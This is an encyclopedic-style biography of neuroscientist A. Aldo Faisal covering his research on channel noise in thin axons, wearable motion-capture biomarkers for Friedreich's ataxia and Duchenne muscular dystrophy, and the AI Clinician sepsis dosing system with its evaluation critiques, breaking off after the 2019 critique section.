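# A. Aldo Faisal: career in neuroscience, machine learning and medical AI

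## Education and research on noise in nerve cells at Cambridge

A. Aldo Faisal is a neuroscientist and computer scientist who studies how brains control movement and builds artificial intelligence for medicine. After studying in Germany, he did doctoral research at Cambridge on random electrical noise in nerve fibres. He moved to Imperial College London in 2009 to set up his own laboratory and is now Professor of AI and Neuroscience there. Since 2019 he has directed a centre at Imperial that trains doctoral students in AI for healthcare. Since 1 January 2022 he has also held the chair of Digital Health at the University of Bayreuth in Germany. The dates come from the University of Bayreuth and from *Prof. Dr. Aldo Faisal*, the German Ethics Council's profile of him as one of its members.

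### Training in Germany and Cambridge

The biographical sketch on Imperial College London's staff page, *Professor Aldo Faisal*, is the fullest account of his early years. Faisal read computer science and physics in Germany and wrote his *Diplomarbeit*, the equivalent of a master's thesis, with Helge Ritter on non-linear dynamical systems and neural networks. He then moved to Emmanuel College, Cambridge, to study biology. His MPhil thesis there, with Tom Matheson in Malcolm Burrows's group, was on a complex movement in freely moving insects.

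In 2001, Faisal and Matheson published a study of how desert locusts get back on their feet after landing upside down. They laid the locusts on their backs, filmed them, ran fine wires into the leg muscles of some, and fed the measured joint angles into a computer model that could show the locust from any side. The locusts righted themselves mainly by pushing one hind leg against the table until the body rolled over, usually in about 0.6 seconds. Most of them favoured one side.

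Faisal did his PhD with Simon Laughlin in Cambridge's Zoology Department, studying why nerve cells' responses vary, on a fellowship from the Boehringer Ingelheim foundation. Sources disagree on the year of the degree. The German Ethics Council gives 2006, while the recruitment site AcademicJobs gives 2004, with the MPhil in 2000. Imperial College London lists the doctorate without a year. *Effect of channel noise on the propagating AP wave form*, a 2004 conference abstract by Faisal and Laughlin, lists him in the Zoology Department, with a paper on spontaneous nerve signals still under submission, which fits either date. The Council's date is probably safer because it comes from an official biography, although that biography calls Faisal a professor at Imperial from 2009, whereas the University of Bayreuth says he became an associate professor and only later a full professor.

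Wolfson College, Cambridge, then elected him a junior research fellow, and he joined the Engineering Department to work with Daniel Wolpert on how people control their movements. According to the Imperial page, he also worked "between and after his studies" in management consulting at McKinsey and as a "quant", or mathematical analyst, at the investment bank Credit Suisse. The page gives no dates for either job.

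### Why thin axons are noisy

An axon is the thin fibre along which a nerve cell sends signals to other cells. These signals, called action potentials or spikes, are brief electrical pulses. They are generated by ion channels, which are protein pores in the cell's membrane. Sodium channels open first and let positive charge in, which raises the voltage and opens more sodium channels. Potassium channels open later and bring the voltage back down. Each channel is either open or shut, and heat makes it switch between the two at random, with probabilities that depend on the voltage. The resulting random electrical fluctuations are called channel noise.

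Physiologists worked out much of this on the squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre across. So many channels take part in its signals that their randomness averages out. Most wiring in a mammal's brain is far thinner. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, give average diameters of 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 micrometres for the local branches of cells in the cortex. A cubic millimetre of grey matter can hold up to 4 kilometres of such branches. Thin axons save space and energy, but Faisal's doctoral research examined whether they can become so thin that chance events in their channels corrupt the signal.

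Two things get worse as the diameter shrinks. One is the input resistance, which measures how far the voltage moves when a given current enters. For a long, uniform axon it is

R = √(Rm · Ra) / (π · d^(3/2)),

where Rm is the resistance of a unit area of membrane, Ra that of the fluid inside and d the diameter. Halving the diameter therefore raises the input resistance about 2.8 times. With the values that Faisal and Laughlin used for one of their model axons, the formula gives about 4 billion ohms at 0.2 micrometres. An open channel has a resistance of roughly 50 billion ohms. If about 100 millivolts drive the sodium current, one channel held open would shift the voltage by some 8 millivolts in that axon, by 19 in an axon of 0.1 micrometres, and by less than 1 in an axon of 1 micrometre. A spike typically starts once the voltage has risen by 10 to 20 millivolts. Real channels usually shut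 again before the membrane has had time to charge, so these figures are ceilings, but they show how a single protein could come to matter.

Thinner axons are also noisier because fewer channels contribute to the current. In their review *Channel noise in neurons*, White, Rubinstein and Kay give the ratio of the fluctuation to the average current as √((1 − p)/(Np)), for N channels that are each open with probability p. For 1,000 channels, the current fluctuates by about 3 per cent when half of them are open and by about 31 per cent when one in a hundred is open. The number of channels that take part in the rise of a spike is proportional to the diameter to the power 3/2, since both the circumference and the length of membrane affected increase with thickness. The relative noise is therefore proportional to the diameter to the power −3/4, so it increases as the axon thins.

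### The lower limit on diameter

Recording from axons this fine is very difficult, so Faisal and Laughlin wrote a simulator that followed the random opening and shutting of the channels. They first reported the results in another conference abstract, *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002). They simulated axons 1 millimetre long and between 0.025 and 3 micrometres thick, with 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels per square micrometre. In axons thinner than 0.1 micrometres, a single channel that stayed open long enough could set off a spike without any input, and these false spikes occurred more than five times a second. Doubling or halving the channel densities did not remove the effect.

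The full paper followed in 2005, with John White joining Faisal and Laughlin as a co-author. It compared two different axons, one from the mammalian cortex and one from the squid. *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, quotes the paper's finding that spontaneous spikes passed 0.02 a second, or one every 50 seconds, at a diameter of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. In thinner axons the rate rose exponentially, and between 0.08 and 0.10 micrometres the axon became useless for communication. Earlier theorists had put the critical diameter considerably higher. The 2005 estimate was lower because it used newer measurements of single channels and a model that tracked a channel's several closed states.

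A second entry, BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, lists critical diameters of 0.15 micrometres for the mammalian axon and 0.2 micrometres for the squid axon. Faisal, White and Laughlin take the similarity as a sign that the limit depends little on biophysical detail. Two axons are a small sample, but they have different channels and work at temperatures about 30 degrees apart.

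The best support for the prediction comes from anatomy. The smallest axons in the central nervous system measure about 0.1 micrometres across, according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of smallest axons in the central nervous system*. This agreement is striking, but it cannot prove that noise stopped axons from getting thinner, because something else might set the same limit. Lack of room does not seem to be the reason. *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons*, from another group, describes the diameter needed to house an axon's molecular machinery as "quite small". Energy is a more serious alternative explanation. In later simulations of compartments a few micrometres across, *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports both a steep rise in spontaneous firing and too little volume for the mitochondria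 needed to power the spikes.

### What happens to a spike on its way

An axon 0.2 or 0.3 micrometres thick is above the limit and usable. In the 2007 paper, Faisal and Laughlin asked how good the signal is at the far end. They sent the same fluctuating current into one end of a simulated axon, 0.2 micrometres thick and 2 millimetres long, for ten seconds, and repeated this 60 times. Only the random numbers that governed the channels differed between trials, so every difference in the output came from channel noise. Simulating one set of parameters took several weeks.

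About one spike a second appeared without any input to cause it. Others arrived early or late, and the standard deviation of their timing rose from 0.38 milliseconds at the start of the axon to about 0.6 milliseconds at 2 millimetres. Some spikes produced by the same moment of the stimulus split into distinct groups, several milliseconds apart, which drifted further apart as they travelled. Under 1 per cent of spikes were lost. Together, these effects cut the information in the signal from about 3.5 bits per spike to about 2.6, a loss of roughly a quarter before the signal had reached a synapse, the junction where one cell passes its message to the next.

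That last figure comes from a hybrid axon that no animal has, with squid-type channels in a high-resistance membrane of the mammalian kind. Faisal and Laughlin added a rodent axon in a second set of simulations, in which they sent single spikes down axons 1 or 2 centimetres long, at least 250 times for each diameter from 0.08 to 1 micrometre. They again saw added spikes, jitter and rare failures in both the rodent and squid models, but no splitting, which needs a train of spikes.

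The jitter arises at the front of the spike. Current flows forward inside the axon from the active part and raises the voltage of the resting membrane ahead. This current is small, and early in the rise only a few sodium channels feed it, so the spike speeds up if a few more than usual open. To check this, Faisal and Laughlin compared the fastest and slowest of 250 runs. The distance the fast spike gained closely followed its extra forward current, which in turn followed the extra sodium that had entered early in the rise.

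Spikes also occasionally jumped several hundred micrometres ahead, to a spot where several neighbouring sodium channels happened to be open and the membrane was already a few millivolts closer to firing. In one run, a spike jumped from 1,550 to 1,900 micrometres along a 0.1-micrometre axon. Faisal and Laughlin named this "stochastic microsaltatory conduction", after the regular jumps that spikes make along axons with a fatty myelin sheath.

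Splitting is the oddest of the effects, because purely random delays should form a single group. Separate groups mean that some spikes are persistently fast and others persistently slow, so the axon must retain some trace of what has just passed through it. Faisal and Laughlin located that trace in the channels' closed states. After a burst of activity, the way the channels are spread across these states varies from trial to trial, and the differences last for many milliseconds. Splitting vanished when they made the moves between closed states deterministic, though they did not publish those runs.

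This also explains much of their disagreement with earlier work. Previous simulations had produced jitter of 0.001 to 0.01 milliseconds in axons of similar thickness, and other theorists had argued that the current driving a spike forward was too strong for noise to disturb. Faisal and Laughlin replied that the older models had left out the random moves between closed states and had used steps in space and time 10 to 100 times coarser, which averaged the noise away. In their own simulations, the forward current was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the current needed to start a spike from rest.

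Spikes rarely fail because, once one is under way, a great many sodium channels would have to stay shut together to stop it. Faisal and Laughlin suspected that where physiologists do see spikes fail, the circuit is blocking them as part of its function.

### A test in crickets

Five years later another group, Aldworth, Bender and Miller, measured conduction noise in living house crickets (*Information Transmission in Cercal Giant Interneurons Is Unaffected by Axonal Conduction Noise*, 2012). They recorded from eight nerve cells that respond to air movements, placing two electrodes about 9 millimetres apart on each axon and timing spikes between them. The trip took around 2.5 milliseconds and varied by 0.032 milliseconds on average. In the three cells where they made the comparison, the timing of the spikes at their origin already varied by about 1.5 milliseconds. Independent sources of jitter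 add as squares, so the extra variation along the axon makes practically no difference, and the group found no measurable loss of information there.

Failures were rare here too, with 36 of 4,077 spikes (0.9 per cent) not arriving. The paper incorrectly gives the rate as about 0.1 per cent. Each of the 36 was the second of two spikes in very quick succession.

The cricket axons are 10 to 20 micrometres thick, so the finding does not refute the theory, although the paper's title reads as if it does. They are 50 to 100 times as thick as the simulated axon that lost a quarter of its information, and at least 20 times the 0.5 micrometres above which Faisal and Laughlin expected axons to be reliable. By the scaling rule, relative channel noise should be some 20 to 30 times weaker in the cricket, if the density of channels is the same. Aldworth and colleagues drew the same conclusion and expected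 larger losses in thin axons. When they raised the jitter in a model of their own cells, information fell by 10 per cent with 1 millisecond of jitter and by up to 70 per cent with 10 milliseconds. The cricket results agree with the theory's prediction that noise has little effect in thick axons, but do not test its prediction of larger losses in thin ones.

A simulation can exclude every other source of variation, which no experiment can do. It can therefore show that channel noise alone is enough to produce these effects, if channels behave as the model assumes. To test how much the results depended on those assumptions, Faisal and Laughlin raised and lowered channel densities, conductances, membrane resistance and temperature by half. Each time, the effects persisted, the axon became too noisy to use, or it stopped firing.

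Simulation cannot establish the value of those quantities in a real fibre 0.2 micrometres thick, or the size of the loss in a living brain. The models also had no branches or swellings at synapses, where a spike is easier to disturb. Faisal and Laughlin called a direct test "very straightforward", since an experimenter could repeat the stimulus on an axon of the right size and look for the same patterns. They also proposed cooling the axon, which should make the noise worse, or blocking some of its sodium channels, which should increase the jitter. In the same paper, they explained why the effect could have escaped notice. Experimenters often do not know the diameter of the axon they are recording from, and the connected pairs of cells they can find usually lie within 500 micrometres of each other, where the expected jitter is only about 0.1 milliseconds.

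### From ion channels to movement

Working with Wolpert, Faisal broadened his research from the single axon to the whole path from the senses to the muscles. The German Ethics Council lists among his selected publications a 2008 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, written with Luc Selen and Wolpert. The review compared existing findings from biophysics, sensory physiology and the study of movement, and examined how much of the variation in each was truly random.

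The paper begins by distinguishing variability from noise, which researchers often confuse. Variability is any difference between repeated trials, and noise is the random part of it. A response can also vary for non-random reasons, for instance because the brain was in a different state when the trial began.

Noise enters with the stimulus itself, since photons reach the eye at random moments and odour molecules drift to the nose by diffusion. Later processing cannot recover information lost at this stage, which may be why animals devote so much energy to good sensors. A fly's light-sensing cells use about a tenth of its energy at rest. At synapses, the number of transmitter molecules in each packet and the place of release both vary. The three authors thought that such sources could account for all the variation seen at many synapses. Axonal noise adds to this variation because the width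 of the arriving spike affects how much transmitter the synapse releases. Faisal and Laughlin had raised this idea in the 2004 abstract, and *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* later explored it in simulations.

The variation in a muscle's force grows in proportion to the force. The nerve cells that control the most muscle fibres start firing last and fire slowest, so the fibres' twitches do not fuse into a smooth pull. Fast movements need more force, so they are less accurate.

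The review then described how a nervous system deals with noise. One way is averaging. If N cells carry the same message with independent noise, the signal grows with N but the noise grows only with the square root of N. Another is to use prior knowledge, for example by giving more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the moment, and experiments in which people combined two senses fitted that rule. Noise can also help by lifting a signal that is too weak to trigger a response over the threshold. People aiming at a small target tense opposing muscles, which adds muscle noise but stiffens the arm and makes the movement more precise overall.

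The three left open how much of the variation in a person's movements comes from muscles and motor nerves, and how much from the commands sent to them. Experiments with people can address that question, and in winter 2009 Faisal set up the Brain & Behaviour Lab at Imperial.

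## Experiments on movement, gaze and disease at Imperial College London

The Brain & Behaviour Lab, like Faisal's post, belongs to both the Department of Computing and the Department of Bioengineering, which lets it combine machine learning with experiments on people and building devices. Imperial College London says the lab aims to understand the brain using principles from engineering, and that this often leads directly to technology for patients.

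Faisal brought his interest in noise from Cambridge. On its website, the Brain & Behaviour Lab describes variation in behaviour as information that brains and machines can use, "instead of just averaging it away". Its researchers record people's eyes, hands and whole bodies during natural tasks and fit statistical models to the recordings. They then use the models to control devices or measure illness. Imperial College London calls part of this programme a "Bioinformatics of Behaviour", meaning methods that automatically label and measure large recordings of people and animals.

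According to the German Ethics Council, Faisal has also directed the Behaviour Analytics Lab at Imperial's Data Science Institute since 2016. The lab focuses on data from everyday sensors and digital services. Its aims include predicting how well people will perform, inferring stress from their behaviour, and developing digital biomarkers, which are measures of health or disease computed from sensor data. The two labs overlap, and both are listed as affiliations on the clinical studies his group published in 2023.

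### Control by gaze and a third thumb

Many people who cannot use their arms can still move their eyes. In 2012, Abbott and Faisal described a very cheap eye tracker that estimated where a person was looking in three dimensions. They presented it as a complement to brain–machine interfaces, which take commands from brain activity. Depth matters because a robot arm, unlike a cursor on a screen, has to reach a point in the room.

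Shafti, Orlov and Faisal (2018), in *Gaze-based, Context-aware Robotic System for Assisted Reaching and Grasping*, connected three-dimensional gaze tracking to a robot that helps a person reach and grasp. In earlier work, patients had steered an arm exoskeleton in two directions by looking at points on a flat surface. In the new system, the user's gaze starts a simple action, so the user doesn't have to steer every joint. The software combines these actions into a longer task using information about the context and an "action grammar", a set of rules for which action can follow which. For example, looking at a cup could mean "grasp it" when the robot's hand is empty and "pour here" when it holds a bottle.

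People also look at things they don't want to pick up, which engineers call the Midas touch problem. *MIDAS* (2022) addresses it by using a deep-learning model to predict a person's intended action from their natural eye movements.

The third thumb adds a limb instead of replacing a lost function. In *The Supernumerary Robotic 3rd Thumb for Skilled Music Tasks* (2018), Cunningham, Hapsari and colleagues built a motorised finger that lets a pianist press keys beyond the hand's natural span, to study whether people can learn to use an extra limb as if it were their own. In a first test on a grand piano, people new to the device were playing pieces with 11 fingers within a few hours. This fast learning does not show whether the thumb ever feels like part of the body. Shafti and colleagues studied piano players with a robotic third thumb again in 2021.

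### A motion-capture suit for Friedreich's ataxia

Friedreich's ataxia is an inherited disease that gradually destroys coordination and often damages the heart. In most patients, a long stretch of repeated DNA partly silences the gene for frataxin, a protein that cells need to produce energy. The disease worsens so slowly that a trial may take two years to show whether a drug has helped.

In *A wearable motion capture suit and machine learning predict disease progression in Friedreich's ataxia*, Kadirvelu, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) tried to detect the disease's progression sooner. They recruited nine patients and nine healthy controls matched for age and sex. The patients visited Hammersmith Hospital up to four times over nine months, and the controls came once. All participants wore an elastic jacket and trousers with 17 motion sensors while they walked eight metres and, in a seated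 task, put nine pegs into a board and took them out. Clinicians normally record only how long these tasks take.

The team calculated 31 measures from each recording of the walk and 33 from each recording of the peg test. For one measure, they divided the space around the body into two-centimetre cubes and counted how many the moving joints had passed through. Patients used almost twice as much space as controls when they walked. For another, the team counted the independent patterns of joint movement needed to account for 80 per cent of the variation in a walk, which was two for controls and at least five for patients. They also measured how far the head swayed relative to the hips, which doctors usually judge by eye.

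No single measure tracked the disease well, so Kadirvelu and colleagues combined several using Gaussian process regression, a method that fits flexible curves and estimates how uncertain its predictions are. They left out one person at a time, trained the model on everyone else and predicted that person's scores on two clinical scales. These were SARA, on which assessors rate walking, speech and coordination from 0 to 40 in total, and SCAFI, which combines three timed tests.

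The predictions accounted for 79% of the variation in same-day SARA scores using the walk (R² = 0.79) and 51% using the pegs (R² = 0.51). These results include the healthy controls, who all scored zero on SARA. Including them makes the task easier because telling patients from healthy people accounts for some of the variation.

The forecasts are more informative because they involve only patients. The model predicted SARA scores nine months later with an R² of 0.80 from the first day's walk and 0.85 from the pegs, compared with 0.47 from the first day's SARA score. For SCAFI, the suit data gave 0.75 from the walk and 0.86 from the pegs, compared with 0.21 from the first day's SCAFI score. Kadirvelu and colleagues describe the suit as 1.7 times more precise than SARA and 4 times more precise than SCAFI, figures that match the ratios of these R² values. Measured by typical error, the improvement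 is about 1.6 to 1.9 times for SARA and 1.8 to 2.4 times for SCAFI. That is still large, but it comes from eight patients, because one had dropped out.

The suit data also predicted how active the frataxin gene was in patients' blood cells, with an R² of 0.59 from the walking task and 0.53 from the peg task. The total clinical scores barely predicted it. Brogan's Imperial press release, *Wearable tech, AI and clinical teams join to change the face of trial monitoring*, overstated the result by describing it as an accurate measurement that needed no biological samples. An R² of 0.59 leaves 41 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the team needed blood samples to train the model.

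These patients were atypical. Friedreich's ataxia usually begins in childhood, but all except one fell ill after the age of 18, and eight of the nine could walk.

### Everyday movement in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, and patients survive on average only into their late teens or twenties. In *Wearable full-body motion tracking of activities of daily living predicts disease trajectory* (2023), Ricotti, Kadirvelu and colleagues followed 21 boys with the disease, aged 6 to 17, and 17 healthy boys. Three of the patients could no longer walk. The patients visited Great Ormond Street Hospital at the start of the study, after six months and after a year.

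Trials usually rely on tests such as the six-minute walk, which measures how far a boy can walk in that time. The North Star assessment scores 17 activities, including hopping and getting up from the floor, and another scale assesses the arms. Results on some of these tests depend on motivation as well as muscle function, and three boys refused the six-minute walk on at least one visit. The study therefore also recorded ordinary behaviour. The boys wore 17 sensors attached with Velcro while they ate lunch in the canteen, built Lego, climbed stairs if they could and had up to an hour of free play, with no encouragement to do their best.

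Ricotti and colleagues reduced these recordings to nine kinds of "ethomic fingerprint", a term from large-scale studies of fruit-fly behaviour. The fingerprints included the speed of the hands and feet and the share of time each joint was moving. Boys with Duchenne moved through less space than healthy boys, the opposite of the ataxia result. Using the same kind of regression as in the ataxia study, the researchers predicted from everyday movement how far a boy walked in six minutes on the same visit, with a typical error of 27 metres.

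Six months ahead, the suit forecasts had a typical error of 31 metres, compared with 53 metres for forecasts from the walking test itself. On the North Star scale, which has a maximum of 34 points, the error was 2.3 points for the suit forecasts and 3.0 for the clinical ones. On the arm scale, the errors were 1.7 and 2.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the suit forecasts came from 13 London boys, while the clinical forecasts also drew on 44 boys from the Gemelli Hospital in Rome. More data should help a forecast, but a more varied group can be harder to predict.

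The team then built a new scale of the disease. Existing tests can improve until about the age of seven, because a young boy is still developing while his muscles weaken. The new scale, called the KineDMD biomarker, can only rise. It gives the severity Y at each age as

Y(age) = [tanh(α · age − β) − tanh(−β)] / [tanh(25α − β) − tanh(−β)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function, α sets how steeply the curve rises and β sets when. The formula makes Y equal 0 at birth and 1 at age 25. A search program tried different values of α and β and kept the curve that the movement data could predict best. From clinical experience, the team also required a value between 0.01 and 0.15 at age 5 and between 0.5 and 0.8 at age 15.

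The resulting curve lay within the margins of error of an MRI measure of how much muscle has turned to fat. The MRI data were not used to fit the curve, so the agreement is encouraging. However, some of the agreement came from the limits set on the curve, which forced a slow start and ruled out a straight line, since that would give 0.2 at age 5. The curve also extends well beyond the ages of the boys in the study.

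### How many patients a trial needs

A more precise measure can make a trial smaller because random variation hides the effect of a drug. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of patients in each is roughly

n = 15.7 · (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the effect the trial should detect and σ is the random spread of the results. The factor 15.7 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Suppose a drug preserves 20 metres of walking distance. With a spread of 50 metres, the trial needs about 98 patients per group. With a spread of 25 metres it needs about 25, so halving the noise cuts the trial to a quarter.

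In a 2025 interview with Schenker in *Interview Of The Week*, Faisal gave much larger reductions, saying that Duchenne trials could use 16 patients instead of 150 and ataxia trials nine instead of 60. Estimates published in 2023 had varied widely, as a comparison of the interview and Brogan's release with BBC News' *Motion capture tech from Avatar films used in disease research* and Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Wearable technology and AI could improve clinical trials of the future* (2023) shows.

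| Source | Duchenne trial | Friedreich's ataxia trial |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News, 2023 | From 100 patients to 15 | No figure |
| Brogan, 2023 | To a quarter of the usual number | From over 160 patients to 10 |
| Great Ormond Street Hospital, 2023 | To half the usual number | No figure |
| Schenker, 2025 | From 150 patients to 16 | From 60 patients to 9 |

Neither pair of Faisal's figures appears in the text of the two papers. The starting figure for Duchenne is reasonable, since *Normative data on spontaneous stride velocity, stride length, and walking activity* reports that major trials needed over 100 patients per group for 18 months to two years. For ataxia, Kadirvelu and colleagues do not mention the figure of 60, but cite an estimate that a two-year trial would need 230 patients, or 118 if all of them can walk, to detect a halving of the disease's progress on SARA.

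A rough check can use the published errors, assuming that a trial compared each patient with their own forecast, that the forecast error replaced σ, and that the drug's effect stayed the same. With the Duchenne errors, the trial would need about 51 patients instead of 150 using the six-minute walk, 81 using the arm scale and 91 using the North Star scale. Cutting the number to 16 would require forecast errors a third as large as the conventional ones, but the best in the paper were 58 per cent as large. For ataxia, the R² values give between 11 and 23 patients instead of 60, which is much closer to Faisal's figure of nine.

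Brogan's figures for ataxia seem to be the numbers of patients used to build two forecasting models, not the numbers needed to test a drug. Kadirvelu and colleagues reported that a model built on seven patients in the suit forecast better than one built on clinical scores from 164 patients in a larger European study. The forecasts also covered different periods, nine months for the suit model and 12 months for the other.

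### Collaborators, Ethomix and use in drug trials

Faisal conceived and supervised the ataxia study with Richard Festenstein of Imperial and the MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences. Paola Giunti, who heads the Ataxia Centre at University College London (UCL), assessed and provided patients. Valeria Ricotti and Thomas Voit, of UCL's Great Ormond Street Institute of Child Health, conceived the Duchenne study with Faisal. Balasundaram Kadirvelu, a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial, worked on the code and analysis for both studies.

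Accounts of how the collaboration began differ. The MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences traces it to a dinner for the Medical Research Council's 105th anniversary, which would have been in 2018. According to the ataxia paper's acknowledgements, it began with the council's centennial exhibition, where the suit was shown to the public before the team made it a scientific tool. The exhibition is the more likely origin, because Gavriel and colleagues were already publishing on body sensors for trials in neurodegenerative disease in 2015.

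The method's developers also carried out both studies, and four of them, including Faisal, are named as inventors on a patent application for it. The code is public, but other researchers must request the patient data. Both studies had many measurements and few patients, which makes it easy to find patterns that do not hold elsewhere. To guard against this, the teams selected measurements in repeated rounds, leaving out one person each time, and then scored everyone using the set chosen in most rounds. Since each person's data was used in every round but one, it could still have influenced which measurements were used to score that person. Testing the method on new patients would show how much this affected the results.

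In 2023, the researchers told BBC News that they were seeking approval to use motion capture in drug trials for both diseases, and that the trials could begin in two years. Faisal told Schenker in 2025 that the team had spun out a company, Ethomix Ltd, to make drug development cheaper, faster and less risky with biomarkers discovered by AI. He did not name a drug trial that had used them. *Synthesis and Biological Profile of Omaveloxolone*, a 2025 review of ataxia treatment, reports that two independent groups predicted clinical scores from wearable sensors, but says only that the technology could make trials smaller and shorter.

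A simpler measure is more established in Duchenne. A sensor on the ankle records a boy's walking at home, and software calculates the speed that only his fastest 5 per cent of strides exceed. *Wearable sensors in paediatric neurology*, another 2025 review, describes its use in a drug trial with data from 52 boys. The company stopped the trial because the drug did not help, but the stride measure had detected change by week 12, the six-minute walk by week 36 and the North Star assessment by week 48. According to Sarepta Therapeutics' *Wearable devices and future rare disease clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency now accepts stride speed as the main outcome in trials with Duchenne patients aged four and over.

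## The AI Clinician: from hospital records to tests in intensive care

The AI Clinician, probably Faisal's best-known work in medicine, uses reinforcement learning to suggest doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Faisal developed it with Matthieu Komorowski, an intensive care doctor who was doing a PhD at Imperial, and Anthony Gordon of Imperial's Department of Surgery and Cancer. Leo Anthony Celi, of MIT and a Boston teaching hospital, and Omar Badawi, of the device maker Philips, helped design the experiments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described the first version.

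### The dosing problem

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs no longer get enough blood. About 250,000 people in the UK develop sepsis each year and 48,000 of them die, according to Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registry entry for the system's first hospital study.

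Besides treating the infection, doctors can raise blood pressure in two ways. Fluids given into a vein increase blood volume, and drugs called vasopressors tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Excess fluid builds up and can harm the organs, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Guidelines recommend starting with fluids and adding vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but they give limited help in balancing the two for a particular patient, and practice varies widely.

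### How the system chooses a dose

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method that finds which actions lead to the highest long-run reward. It produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A program usually learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so the team used records of treatments that doctors had already given.

The team took 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They used 80 per cent of them to build the model and the rest to choose among 500 versions of it. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions from a Philips database covering hospitals across the United States.

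The AI Clinician learnt from 13,666 admissions, and most of the others were used to test it. Publicity blurred this division. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* described a system that had analysed 96,000 patients' records, and in the news report *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, Gordon said it had learnt from 100,000.

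The researchers split as much as 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering program grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. For each step, the team recorded the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They divided each treatment into five levels, from none to the top quarter of doses, which gave 25 combinations. They assigned a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The Philips database did not record 90-day survival, so the test there used survival in hospital.

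The team counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each combination of doses, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. The value Q of giving dose a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · V(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching each one, R the reward received on arrival and V the value of continuing from there. The factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

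Suppose that 60 per cent of patients in one state become stable on a low dose of vasopressor, compared with 30 per cent without the drug, and the rest become unstable. Suppose also that 90 per cent of stable patients and 60 per cent of unstable ones survive, with the outcome known one step later. The stable state is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 and the unstable state 20. The low dose is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) = 55.4, compared with 0.99 × (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20) = 37.6 for no drug, so the policy recommends the low dose.

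Real patients pass through many states and can return to earlier ones. The program therefore starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state and switches to the best dose in each. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

### Why matching doses do not prove a benefit

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the Philips database received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, but would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the policy. The main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones, and rose the further doses were above or below them.

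This does not show that following the advice saves lives, because doctors base doses partly on how ill a patient is. A patient whose circulation is collapsing gets far more treatment than usual and is far more likely to die. If the 48 variables miss part of what the doctor can see, the system groups this patient with healthier ones and recommends a more ordinary dose. If the patient then dies, the death is recorded alongside a large gap between the given and recommended doses, whichever dose was right. Even a rule that recommended an average dose for everyone could produce a similar pattern. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, treats such unrecorded reasons for treatment as a core problem for the field.

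The team reduced one source of bias by excluding patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn because they were dying. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged another weakness in how the team measured the gap. The published graph used each patient's average gap, so someone who received a litre more than the AI recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

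The 2018 paper also estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed the policy throughout. This is called off-policy evaluation: estimating how well a policy would do from data recorded while people followed a different one. The method gave each patient's record a weight that was, in simplified form,

w = Π [πAI(a | s) / πdoctors(a | s)],

the product over all steps of how likely the system was to choose the dose actually given, divided by how likely doctors were to choose it. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

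A single disagreement between doctor and system would normally reduce a record's weight to zero. To avoid this, the team assumed that the system would choose its preferred dose 99 per cent of the time and one of the others 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, one disagreement makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, for doses that doctors chose equally often. Records averaged about 14 steps, so the estimate depends heavily on the few patients whose doctors agreed with the system almost throughout.

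In the Philips data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. Allowing for the discount over 14 steps, the doctors' value corresponds to a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital. The AI policy's value corresponds to about 2 per cent. It is hard to believe that better dosing alone could reduce deaths that much, and the team did not predict that it would. Imperial College London estimates a 10 per cent relative reduction in deaths, or over 1,000 lives saved a year in the UK.

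### The 2019 critique and reply

The sharpest early criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University and Georgia Tech, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They noted that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone had scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the system. They blamed the evaluation method, in which patients who die despite good care count against the doctors but barely affect the AI policy's score if it recommends something else. The system could therefore look better simply by disagreeing with doctors in difficult cases.

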